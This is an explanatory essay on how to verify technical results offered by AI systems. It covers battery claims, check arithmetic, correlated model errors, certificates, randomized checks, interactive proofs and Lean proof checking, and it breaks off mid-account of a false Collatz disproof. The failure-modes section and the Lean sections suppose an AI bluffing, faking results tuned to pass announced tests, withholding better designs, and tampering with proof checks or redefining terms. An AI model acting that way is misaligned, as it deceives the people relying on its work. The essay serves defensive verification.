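# Verifying technical breakthroughs offered by an AI before relying on them

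## What has to be true before an AI's result can be relied on

AI systems now produce technical results, such as mathematical proofs, chemical reactions and candidate enzymes, that few people can fully follow. Verification means finding out whether such a result holds before anyone depends on it. A claimed breakthrough is a result that an AI has presented but nobody else has yet established. The verifier is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on it.

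A battery firm might have to verify an AI system's design for a solid-state cell, in which a solid material replaces the liquid that carries ions through an ordinary lithium-ion cell. The new cell is supposed to store 400 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 250 to 300 for good commercial cells, and to last ten years in a car. If the firm believes the AI, it will spend well over a billion dollars on a factory. None of the firm's engineers can tell from reading the design whether the cell will work.

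### Three questions about one cell

The firm needs to know whether the result is true, whether it is the result the firm asked for, and whether it will hold in the planned use. People easily take a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three. A 2026 dispute over a claim by the Finnish company Donut Lab shows why they need separate answers, though no AI was involved. In January Donut Lab announced a solid-state battery ready for production vehicles. In September the Finnish research centre VTT measured one of its cells at 409.3 watt-hours per kilogram at 25 °C (Hentunen, 2026, *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*). Even Electrek, a severe critic, accepts the measurement as legitimate (*Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test*). The claim is therefore true for the energy density of that one cell.

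VTT did not examine the chemistry, so its test does not establish whether the cell was solid-state. An earlier report on charging speed, Haavisto and Hentunen's *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 Charge Performance Test* (2026), noted only that the customer had identified the cells as solid-state. The energy density does not settle the question either, because, as Electrek pointed out, Amprius already sells a cell with a liquid electrolyte rated at 450 watt-hours per kilogram. A firm that had ordered a solid-state cell would have an accurate measurement of what might be the wrong kind of cell. Mathematicians face the same problem when a valid proof may not prove the intended theorem, which is why the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement and the proof separately in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

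The evidence must also cover the planned use. Hentunen ran two slow cycles, following the customer's test plan, on a battery that Donut Lab claims will last up to 100,000 cycles. Donut Lab's chief executive has also said, according to Electrek, that customers will get a different cell from the one being tested. Other developers' results have similar gaps. A team in Hong Kong built a cell that kept 90% of its capacity over 200 cycles, but the prototype that reached 467 watt-hours per kilogram was a different device. PSM7's *Батарея без анода пройшла 200 циклів і зберегла 90% ємності* explains that the developers still have to learn how such cells behave under faster charging, at other temperatures and over many more cycles, and whether a manufacturer can form the same protective layer evenly in large cells at an acceptable cost.

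An AI can find what it was asked to find without showing that the finding will work for its hoped-for use. Biologists at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude to search DNA data for interesting new examples of a particular enzyme, and it picked out an unusual repeating pattern. The hoped-for use is gene editing. In the Scripps News report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results very interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

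### Four ways an offer can fail

An AI's offer of a result can fail in four ways. The AI may make an honest mistake, offering a wrong result that it has no reason to doubt. It may bluff, claiming to have a result that it knows it does not have. It may fake a result, delivering as a solution something it knows to be defective. Or it may withhold a result that it has or could produce. Here, an AI "knows" that a result is defective if its own calculations or test runs contain the evidence of the defect, which implies nothing about whether it has an inner life.

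If the AI makes an honest mistake, the battery firm receives a full design that contains a wrong assumption, such as that two materials can touch without reacting. Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one had this problem in an AI-planned search for a new reaction. *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* (UA.News) reports that a robotic laboratory ran 384 experiments before chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all of them were incompatible. Neither the people nor the AI system had noticed beforehand. Expert reading, a recalculation or a trial cell can catch such an error. Ordinary testing works as well as usual here because nobody has arranged the design to get past a test.

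If the AI is bluffing, the firm has much less to check. The AI offers impressive figures, then gives reasons why it can't share the design yet, perhaps until the firm has signed a contract or given it more computing power, so the firm has no cell to test. The useful checks require the AI to produce either a smaller result that would be hard to get without the larger one or, before the firm meets its terms, evidence that the design exists.

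Suppose the AI hands over a design but leaves out its own simulations, which show the cell failing after 300 cycles. To the firm, this faked result looks the same as a genuine one. An AI that gains from being believed has a motive to fake a result, and if it knows that the firm will run two slow cycles at room temperature, it can choose a design that survives them. Repeating the announced test at a better laboratory would not reveal the fault. The firm is more likely to find it with a test the AI could not foresee, run on cells that its own staff have built from materials they bought themselves.

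Withholding is the hardest of the four to detect, because everything the firm receives may be sound. The AI might deliver a cell that stores 300 watt-hours per kilogram and passes every test, and say that it found nothing better. Examining that cell cannot show that a better design exists. The firm needs other evidence, such as what the same system produces when the request or the incentives change, or what a different system finds when given the same problem. The harm is also different, because the firm misses out on a better battery rather than building a factory to make a bad one.

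A firm can rarely tell from a failed test whether the AI made a mistake or cheated. A cell that dies at the 300th cycle looks the same either way. The difference matters for everything else the AI has supplied, because a mistake counts mainly against that design and others that share its assumptions, while a fake casts doubt on every result from the same source, including those that have already passed.

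### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the firm gives the design a 10% chance of being true before it tests anything. It has a check that 95% of true designs pass, and that 10% of false designs pass as well. Out of a thousand such offers, a hundred would be true and 95 of those would pass. Nine hundred would be false, and 90 of those would also pass. The chance that a design is true, given that it has passed, is therefore

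(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.095 / 0.185 ≈ 51%.

Even though the firm's check seems fairly good, about half the designs that pass it are still false, because false offers far outnumbered true ones at the start. How much a second check helps depends on which false designs it stops. The table shows what happens to the thousand offers in several cases, with each check's individual pass rates the same throughout.

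| Checks passed | True designs left | False designs left | Chance that a remaining design is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Two, where the second stops only half of the false designs that passed the first | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two, where the second repeats every error of the first | 95 | 90 | 51% |

The calculation is quicker in odds. The firm starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the design is true. A true design has a 95% chance of passing and a false one has a 10% chance, so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. If a false design were as likely to pass as a true one, a pass would not change the odds.

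A published test result can even count against a claim. The battery researcher Ryan Inis Hughes put the probability that Donut Lab's claims were accurate at 1%, then lowered it to 0.1% after the first test results, according to electrive's *Donut Lab releases second test series on disputed solid-state battery* (2026). That change implies that he considered the data about ten times likelier if the claims were false than if they were true. The figures are one critic's judgment, but others read the tests similarly. A group of more than 20 experts concluded in June that the data matched a conventional lithium-ion battery of about 300 watt-hours per kilogram, according to La Opinión's *Motos eléctricas con baterías de estado sólido*.

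Fakes also change the arithmetic. Suppose 50 of the 900 false designs are fakes that pass every test the firm has announced, and the other 850 are honest mistakes that pass 10% of the time. A design that passes one check then has a 41% chance of being true, rising to 61% after two passes and 63% after three. By that point nearly all the remaining false designs are fakes, so a fourth check would lower the figure slightly by rejecting a few true designs and no fakes.

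### What makes a check independent

Two checks are independent when their errors are unrelated. If a design does not work, passing one check must not make it more likely to pass the other, and the same must hold if it does work. Checks by different laboratories or organizations may still not be independent, because they may share a sample, a data set or a mistaken assumption.

Donut Lab answered doubts about its chemistry by commissioning a second laboratory, Intertek, which found only 3.4 parts per million of lithium in material from one cell. This appears to be strong evidence that the cell was not an ordinary lithium-ion battery, but the firm cannot combine it with VTT's earlier findings until someone establishes that both laboratories tested the same type of cell. Evertiq's *Donut Labs batteri testat av Intertek* (2026) reports that Intertek had about half a gram of material, from a cell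 that arrived from Donut Lab already dismantled, with nothing to link it to the cell VTT had measured. Donut Lab also chose the samples for both laboratories, and a hand-picked sample would mislead them however carefully they worked.

It also matters whether a reviewer's interests are independent of the claimant's. In the University of Maryland's *Wachsman comments on solid-state battery readiness* (2026), Eric Wachsman, an expert on solid-state batteries who founded his own company in the field, judged that data from one of the Donut Lab tests did not represent real use in cars. He is unlikely to make the same errors as Donut Lab, and the arithmetic depends on that independence, but a firm might still want an opinion from someone with no stake in the market.

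Several AI systems can check the design quickly and cheaply, but they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The 60% figure should not be applied to battery design, because exam questions are a very different task and the models tested are now old. The link with accuracy is more worrying, because a firm would naturally pick the most capable systems as its checkers.

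Taking a vote or an average across models does not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes failed to select a correct answer. Averaging numerical estimates also failed in one comparison in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where pooling 15 models left their bias as large as before, although unrelated biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. Asking an AI to check its own work is even worse. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told where the answers came from, and they were still more likely to accept the ones they had produced themselves.

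Changing the method helps somewhat. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), AI models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if the models wrote both in one formal language, and 21.9% of the time if they used two different languages. On a second set of tasks, using two languages lowered the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. These gains still leave the firm somewhere between the 51% and the 91% in the table. For a battery, a physical test that involves no language model is likely to add more than another model's opinion, provided that the firm chooses the sample.

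### How much proof is enough

A 51% chance that a design works is plenty for some decisions and far too low for others. Suppose the design has probability *p* of working, and a firm that goes ahead with it gains *G* if it works and permanently loses *L* if it fails. The firm comes out ahead on average when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so *p* must exceed *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a successful factory would earn the firm $400 million and a failed one would lose it $1.6 billion, the factory must be at least 80% likely to succeed to justify building it. Provided the checks cover the planned use as well as the energy density, one pass is not enough to reach that threshold, but two independent passes are. If the firm could refit the halls for ordinary cells and recover $1.2 billion, the lasting loss would fall to $400 million and the threshold to 50%, which a single pass just about meets.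 The threshold falls because the firm can undo more of the decision, even though the evidence for the design is the same.

The formula is too lenient toward decisions that are hard to reverse, because it leaves out what the firm would learn by waiting. A pilot line that risks $20 million for a possible gain of $80 million has a bar of only 20%, and it would also produce cells that the firm could test for thousands of cycles before committing to the factory. Google and Molecule.one could similarly risk running 384 experiments on a plan with an undetected flaw because they could run another batch, which a factory would not allow. The chemists replaced the bad ingredient, and UA.News reports 37 successes in the next 96 attempts.

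Some losses also matter more than the money involved. A failure that bankrupts the firm prevents all its later projects, and if the cells catch fire in cars, *L* has to include harm to people who had no part in the decision. Where *L* is a thousand times *G*, the firm needs to be about 99.9% sure that the result is right. Starting from 10%, the result would have to pass five checks like the one described above, with entirely unrelated errors. The firm will struggle to find five such checks for one battery, so it may do better to build something smaller whose failure it could survive.

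## Why some results are easier to check than to find

When a claim is about numbers rather than a battery, a verifier can sometimes reach near-certainty in an hour with pencil and paper. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole told the American Mathematical Society that he had split a 21-digit number into two factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave the result in one line:

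2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

*Lecture sans paroles* (ThatsMaths, 2016) recounts the story of the lecture as Cole's doctoral student Eric Temple Bell later told it. Cole is supposed to have worked out both sides on the blackboard without speaking. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole told Bell in 1911 that finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays."

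Bell may have embellished the story, but Cole's paper confirms that the search was laborious. Cole worked out that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608, then sifted the first sixteen million numbers without finding one. The smaller factor is about twelve times as large as that limit. He then looked for two squares whose difference was 2^67 − 1, because a² − b² factors into (a − b) × (a + b). More sifting reduced the candidates for *a* to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760*x* + 1,160,932,384, and *x* = 287 gave the factors.

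The audience could check the result without following any of this. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The two factors are a certificate, meaning data supplied with a result so that a verifier can confirm it without repeating the search.

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had earlier announced that, by his calculations, neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime, but he gave no factors. As Cole explained, Lucas's method could show that a number had factors without finding them, so anyone who doubted the announcement had to redo the calculation. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which is prime.

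Finding a number's factors is harder than checking them, but how much harder depends on the methods people know. Pomerance's *A Tale of Two Sieves* reports that mathematicians could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers in 1970, but factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming commonplace by 1980. In 1994 Pomerance's own method factored a 129-digit number that a 1970s magazine column had estimated would be safe for 40 quadrillion years, and checking that answer still took one multiplication.

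### What NP means

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes this as the traditional idea of a mathematical proof, which a reader checks line by line. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether 2^67 − 1 has a factor between 1 and a billion. Anyone given the number 193,707,721 can confirm with one division that the answer is yes.

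The definition of NP doesn't require "no" answers to be easy to check. It also doesn't require answers to be hard to find, so NP includes many easy problems. Most researchers believe NP also includes problems that can't be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved it. Whether it does is the open question known as P versus NP.

### Checking a calculation with random numbers

Sometimes an answer can be checked without a separate proof. Suppose an AI gives the product of two matrices, each a table of numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Computing that product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Faster methods exist, but Thaler calls the fastest known one impractical. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product with much less work.

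To check whether C is the product of the two tables A and B, the verifier tosses a coin for each column and writes down the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones. Multiplying a table by a list means multiplying each entry in a row by the matching entry in the list and adding up the results. Each row gives one number, and together these numbers form a new list of the same length. The verifier multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and then multiplies C by *r*. If C is the true product, the two final lists must agree.

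For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product AB has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the AI claims the rows are (4, 6) and (10, 13), so the last entry is wrong. Two coin tosses can produce four lists.

| Random list *r* | B times *r* | A times that | Claimed C times *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
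| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

The verifier catches this error half the time, and it catches any other wrong product, of any size, at least that often. Suppose an entry in C is wrong and the verifier has tossed every coin except the one for that entry's column. At most one result of the last toss can make the two lists agree in the entry's row, so the wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh coins, its chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the large tables, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. Thaler also gives a version that builds the list from powers of one random number and does all the arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime. If that prime is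 around 10^18, a wrong product of this size has about one chance in a hundred trillion of passing a single round.

Passing the firm's battery check multiplied the odds that a design was good by 9.5. Passing twenty rounds of Freivalds' test multiplies the odds that a product is right by at least a million, so a product that started with a 10% chance of being right ends up with odds better than 116,000 to 1. The firm also had to estimate how often false designs pass its check, and fakes made that estimate unreliable. Freivalds' bound covers every wrong product, including one built to deceive, provided the verifier tosses the coins after receiving C. Otherwise, an AI that knew the list would be (1, 0) could deliver the wrong product in the example without being caught.

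Casting out nines, an older check on multiplication, has no such protection. It compares the digit sums of the numbers and misses about one random error in nine. Because the method never varies, someone faking an answer can always get past it by swapping two digits of the true one.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In 1985 computer scientists extended the idea to claims that have no known short certificate. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest computing power asks unpredictable questions of an untrusted and much more powerful prover. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the method as NP with randomness and interaction added and a small chance of error allowed.

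Suppose an AI claims that two networks, each with 100 numbered points joined by lines, are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points would turn one into the other. There are about 10^158 ways to renumber them, but a verifier can test the claim without trying them all. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, renumbers its points at random and asks the AI which network it started from. If the networks differ, a strong enough AI can always tell. If they are the same network with different numbering, the renumbered network is equally likely to have come from either one, so the AI can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

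The verifier needs a precise question and a coin that the AI can't see or predict. The test works even if the AI is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation can recover information that the scrambled network doesn't contain. Thaler's general definition requires that an honest prover with a true claim usually succeeds, and that a prover with a false claim usually fails, whatever strategy it follows. "Usually" can mean as little as two times in three, because repeating the test shrinks the error.

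Interactive proofs can in principle settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. Most researchers think this covers far more than NP. The prover still has to do the work, and Thaler estimates that early general-purpose designs would have taken the prover trillions of years even on short computations. Newer designs have greatly reduced that work. Some are also zero-knowledge, meaning that they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. However, many practical versions protect the verifier only if the prover can't break the cryptography they use, which is a riskier assumption when the prover is a very capable AI.

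An interactive proof may also convince only the person who asked the questions. If the battery firm showed a regulator the transcript, the regulator would have to trust that the firm had chosen its questions unpredictably.

### Reading a proof in a few random places

Checking a random sample of steps is an unreliable way to verify an ordinary written proof. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a referee who reads 20 random steps has a 0.2% chance of finding it. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows that a prover can rewrite any traditional proof so that sampling works. The referee reads a few random places in the new version and, if the theorem being proved is false, is very likely to find something wrong.

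The rewriting works by spreading out differences. In one of Thaler's examples, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. They can be treated as the formulas 2 + *x* + *x*² and 2 + *x*. Evaluating each formula at every *x* from 0 to 10, and keeping only remainders after division by 11, gives two lists of eleven numbers. These agree only at *x* = 0, so checking one random place distinguishes them ten times out of eleven. A full construction also tests whether the text is an encoding of this sort and whether the encoded steps follow from one another.

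The theorem assumes that the prover fixes the whole text before the referee chooses where to look. A prover that could fill in each place on request might invent answers that pass the checks. Once the text is fixed, the prover's honesty no longer matters, because no text could pass most of the tests for a false claim. The prover must therefore either send the entire text or use cryptography to commit to it. Someone must also have written out the proof in full formal detail, which mathematicians rarely did before programs such as Lean.

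### Checking each answer from a program

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) applied similar ideas to ordinary software, proposing a checker that runs alongside a program and tests each answer as it arrives. The checker may run the program on other inputs and compare the results. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes program checking as a compromise between the older methods of proving a program correct for all inputs, which is hard, and testing it on sample inputs, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

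A passed check covers only the answer that was checked, so each new answer needs its own. Blum and Kannan's checkers also assume that the program's reply to a question does not depend on what the checker asked before. An AI that remembers the conversation can adjust its replies to the earlier questions, so the verifier needs a test that works whatever strategy the AI uses, as an interactive proof does.

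### Four classes of claim

These methods all require a claim with an exact mathematical meaning, so they cannot check one such as "This cell will last ten years in a car." Claims fall into four classes by what can settle them.

| What settles the claim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | These two numbers multiply to 2^67 − 1 | The verifier may have asked the wrong question |
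| Measurement | This drug lowers blood pressure over six months | The sample or conditions may differ from real use |
| Judgement | This research plan is the best way to spend the budget | Nobody knows how often the judges accept a bad plan |
| Use | This drug causes no rare harm over twenty years | The answer comes after people have relied on it |

A factorisation belongs in the first row, but a claim that something is the best possible does so only in some cases. Suppose the battery firm asks an AI how many batches of large and small cells to make each week. A large batch earns $5,000 and takes two hours of mixing and one of drying. A small batch earns $4,000 and takes one hour of each. The factory has 100 hours of mixing and 70 of drying. The AI recommends 30 large batches and 40 small ones, which would use all the hours and earn $310,000.

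The firm can check that figure directly, but it also wants to know whether another plan would earn more. The AI can settle this by supplying two numbers, 1 and 3. With L large batches and S small ones, the mixing limit is 2L + S ≤ 100 and the drying limit is L + S ≤ 70. Adding the first limit once and the second three times gives 5L + 4S ≤ 310. The left side is the firm's earnings in thousands of dollars, so no plan can earn more than $310,000. Every linear optimization problem that has a best answer has a set of numbers like this, called a certificate, that proves it.

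For many other optimisation problems, no one knows a quick way to prove that a solution is the best possible. If an AI offers what it says is the shortest round trip through 500 towns, a verifier can add up the distances in a minute, but may have no quick way to confirm that no other route is shorter. The firm is in a worse position when an AI delivers a sound but ordinary cell and says that it found nothing better, because testing the cell doesn't show what the AI found in its search.

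A drug belongs in two rows, because a trial can measure its benefit but may be too small or too short to reveal all its harms. Checking a research plan depends mostly on judgement. Reviewers can measure parts of it, for instance by running a pilot experiment, but if the plan takes ten years, they learn the outcome only after the money is spent. Even then, a failure may be due to bad luck rather than a bad plan. An AI's fluency is most harmful when people have to rely on judgement, because AI output is "plausible by construction", as the blog post *Automation and Validation* puts it, whether or not it is correct. Researchers disagree about how far people can judge plans for making AI safe.

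The verifier has some control over which row a claim falls in. A verifier who asks the AI for the numbers 1 and 3 can confirm with a short sum that the plan is the best one, instead of taking the AI's word for it.

### Where checking is not easier than solving

*Automation and Validation* argues that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it. It concludes that an AI that is right 90% of the time is very valuable if its user can identify the 10% of answers that are wrong. Three kinds of claim make these errors difficult to identify.

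Cole could show his factors, but someone who claims that no solution exists has no solution to show. For example, Paul Seelhoff had published a proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime, meaning that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. In his own paper, Cole called the proof "hardly satisfactory". He did a long calculation to make sure the number was prime, and so did others. Mathematicians have since found short certificates that make it easy to check that a number is prime. Some other negative claims are also easy to check. The equations *x* + *y* = 3 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 7 have no common solution, because doubling the first gives 2*x* + 2*y* = 6.

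For many negative claims, no general short certificate is known, and sampling is a poor substitute. Suppose an AI reports that none of ten million candidate electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through a battery, will meet a firm's target, and the firm tests a thousand at random. It will almost certainly find a good one if 1% of the candidates work, but if the AI is withholding a single good material, the firm has one chance in 10,000 of picking it.

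Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. The trial would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about a hundred of them. Designing the drug may well have cost less than ruling out a harm this rare.

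Random testing is far less likely to find a failure that somebody has hidden deliberately. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of triggering the fault. Freivalds' test also uses random inputs, but it works because the algebra guarantees that any error in a matrix product will show up for at least half of the possible lists. Drugs, batteries and most software have no structure that guarantees a fault will show up this often.

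Even a perfect check is of limited help when the specification is in doubt. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software that its author looked into while doing some work for Amazon's drone program. The software came with a formal proof of correctness, which assumed, among other things, that the two objects were flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The paper remarks that nobody would need collision-avoidance software under such perfect conditions. A computer can confirm that the proof follows from its assumptions, but someone who knows how drones fly has to notice that the assumptions are wrong.

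## Proofs checked by computer

In 1998 the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than oranges in a greengrocer's stack. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to turn the argument into a formal proof, written in a language so strict that a program can check every step. The formal proof took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

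AI systems now produce formal proofs far faster. Hales reports that Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A verifier can therefore ask an AI that claims to have proved a theorem for a formal proof. The verifier must still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, that the proof doesn't rely on a hidden assumption, and that the checking program is reliable. If a written paper accompanies the formal proof, its argument may also differ from the formal one.

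### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Someone writing a new proof can cite any theorem in the library instead of proving it again.

Everything in Lean has a type. The type of 21 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the proof has the type its author claims.

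Suppose the library contains a theorem that *n* + *n* is even for every natural number *n*. Lean treats this theorem as a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the number added to itself is even. The expression "this theorem, applied to 21" is a proof term, and it proves that 21 + 21 is even. If someone offers it as a proof that 42 is even, Lean confirms that 21 is a natural number, substitutes it for *n*, and calculates that 21 + 21 is 42. If someone offers the same term as a proof that 43 is even, Lean rejects it because the numbers don't match. The proof term for a hard theorem may be enormous, but Lean checks it piece by piece in the same way.

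A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. People and AI systems usually write short commands, which a much larger part of Lean, the elaborator, expands into proof terms. A mistake by the AI or the elaborator should do no harm, because the kernel checks the resulting proof terms.

Formal proofs are long because they spell out every step. Specialists call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the written proof's length the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science and gives this as the reason few of the field's theorems exist in Lean.

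Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same position on a clock face. The third supplies a member of any collection that has at least one, without specifying which. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner which shows that a logic of Lean's kind and ordinary set theory can each express the other, if set theory is given some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic, though Werner's result doesn't cover the program that carries out that logic.

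### The right statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false. It allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be defined.

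People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed. For example, if the formal version accidentally required *a* and *b* to be equal, the proof would only have to show that 2 is not the *n*th power of a fraction, which takes a few lines.

An expert can read Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. He also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of this theorem, and the definitions its statement relies on are in around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard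 had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong list would probably make the theorem false, and then Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an error that changed the theorem but left it true.

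Lean code can also prove something other than a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 cases in which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" might easily assume that it does.

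### Hidden assumptions

A formal theorem can have the right name and a valid proof, yet assume something that makes it useless. The Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves online discussions among Lean users, contains a review of a file with a theorem called "RH", for the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. The reviewer found the theorem trivial because it applied only to functions with a certain symmetry between their values at a number *s* and at 1 − *s*. The zeta function lacks that symmetry, because its value is 0 at −2 but about 1.202 at 3, which is 1 − (−2). The theorem therefore did not apply to it.

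An author can also add an assumption as a new axiom, and one false axiom is enough to prove anything. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is 0, so all numbers are equal. The word "sorry" has a similar effect because it tells Lean to accept a missing proof temporarily, and any proof that depends on the missing part is incomplete too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that some commands also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so the verifier has to trust more software.

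Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly, and the list also shows whether the proof is unfinished. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof doesn't rely on any added by the author. However, a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and a dishonest author could use them to tamper with the results. The verifier therefore needs to compare the list with the standard axioms somewhere the author's programs can't interfere.

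### Using Comparator

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, built a tool called Comparator to check proofs that AI systems submit in competitions. The verifier writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go, and lists the axioms the proof may use. The AI supplies a solution file containing the same theorem and a proof.

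According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds each file in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, and exports the contents as plain data. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The comparison must cover definitions because an AI could copy the wording of the Riemann Hypothesis exactly but redefine the zeta function to always equal 1. The hypothesis restricts where the function can equal 0, so it would be trivially true of a function that never does.

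Comparator's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The verifier must control the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the AI's file beforehand, because code in that file could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must work, and the verifier must run the tool without administrator rights. The kernel must also be correct. Comparator can also run nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and then a false proof gets through only if both the kernel and nanoda are wrong.

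Some challenges leave a definition for the AI to fill in, and these need an additional check. Suppose a verifier asks for a statement X and a proof that X is true exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is true, hoping that X will be "true" or "false". The AI could instead define X as the Riemann Hypothesis, and the proof would be immediate and valid. The documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a person, to look at every such answer.

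### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel during the entire release history of Lean 3, the previous major version. AI systems have since become good at finding bugs, and on 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect Comparator, because a malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel.

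Three days later Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that repeating a certain procedure leads to 1 from every positive whole number. The procedure halves an even number and replaces an odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, so 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have never found an exception. The disproof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

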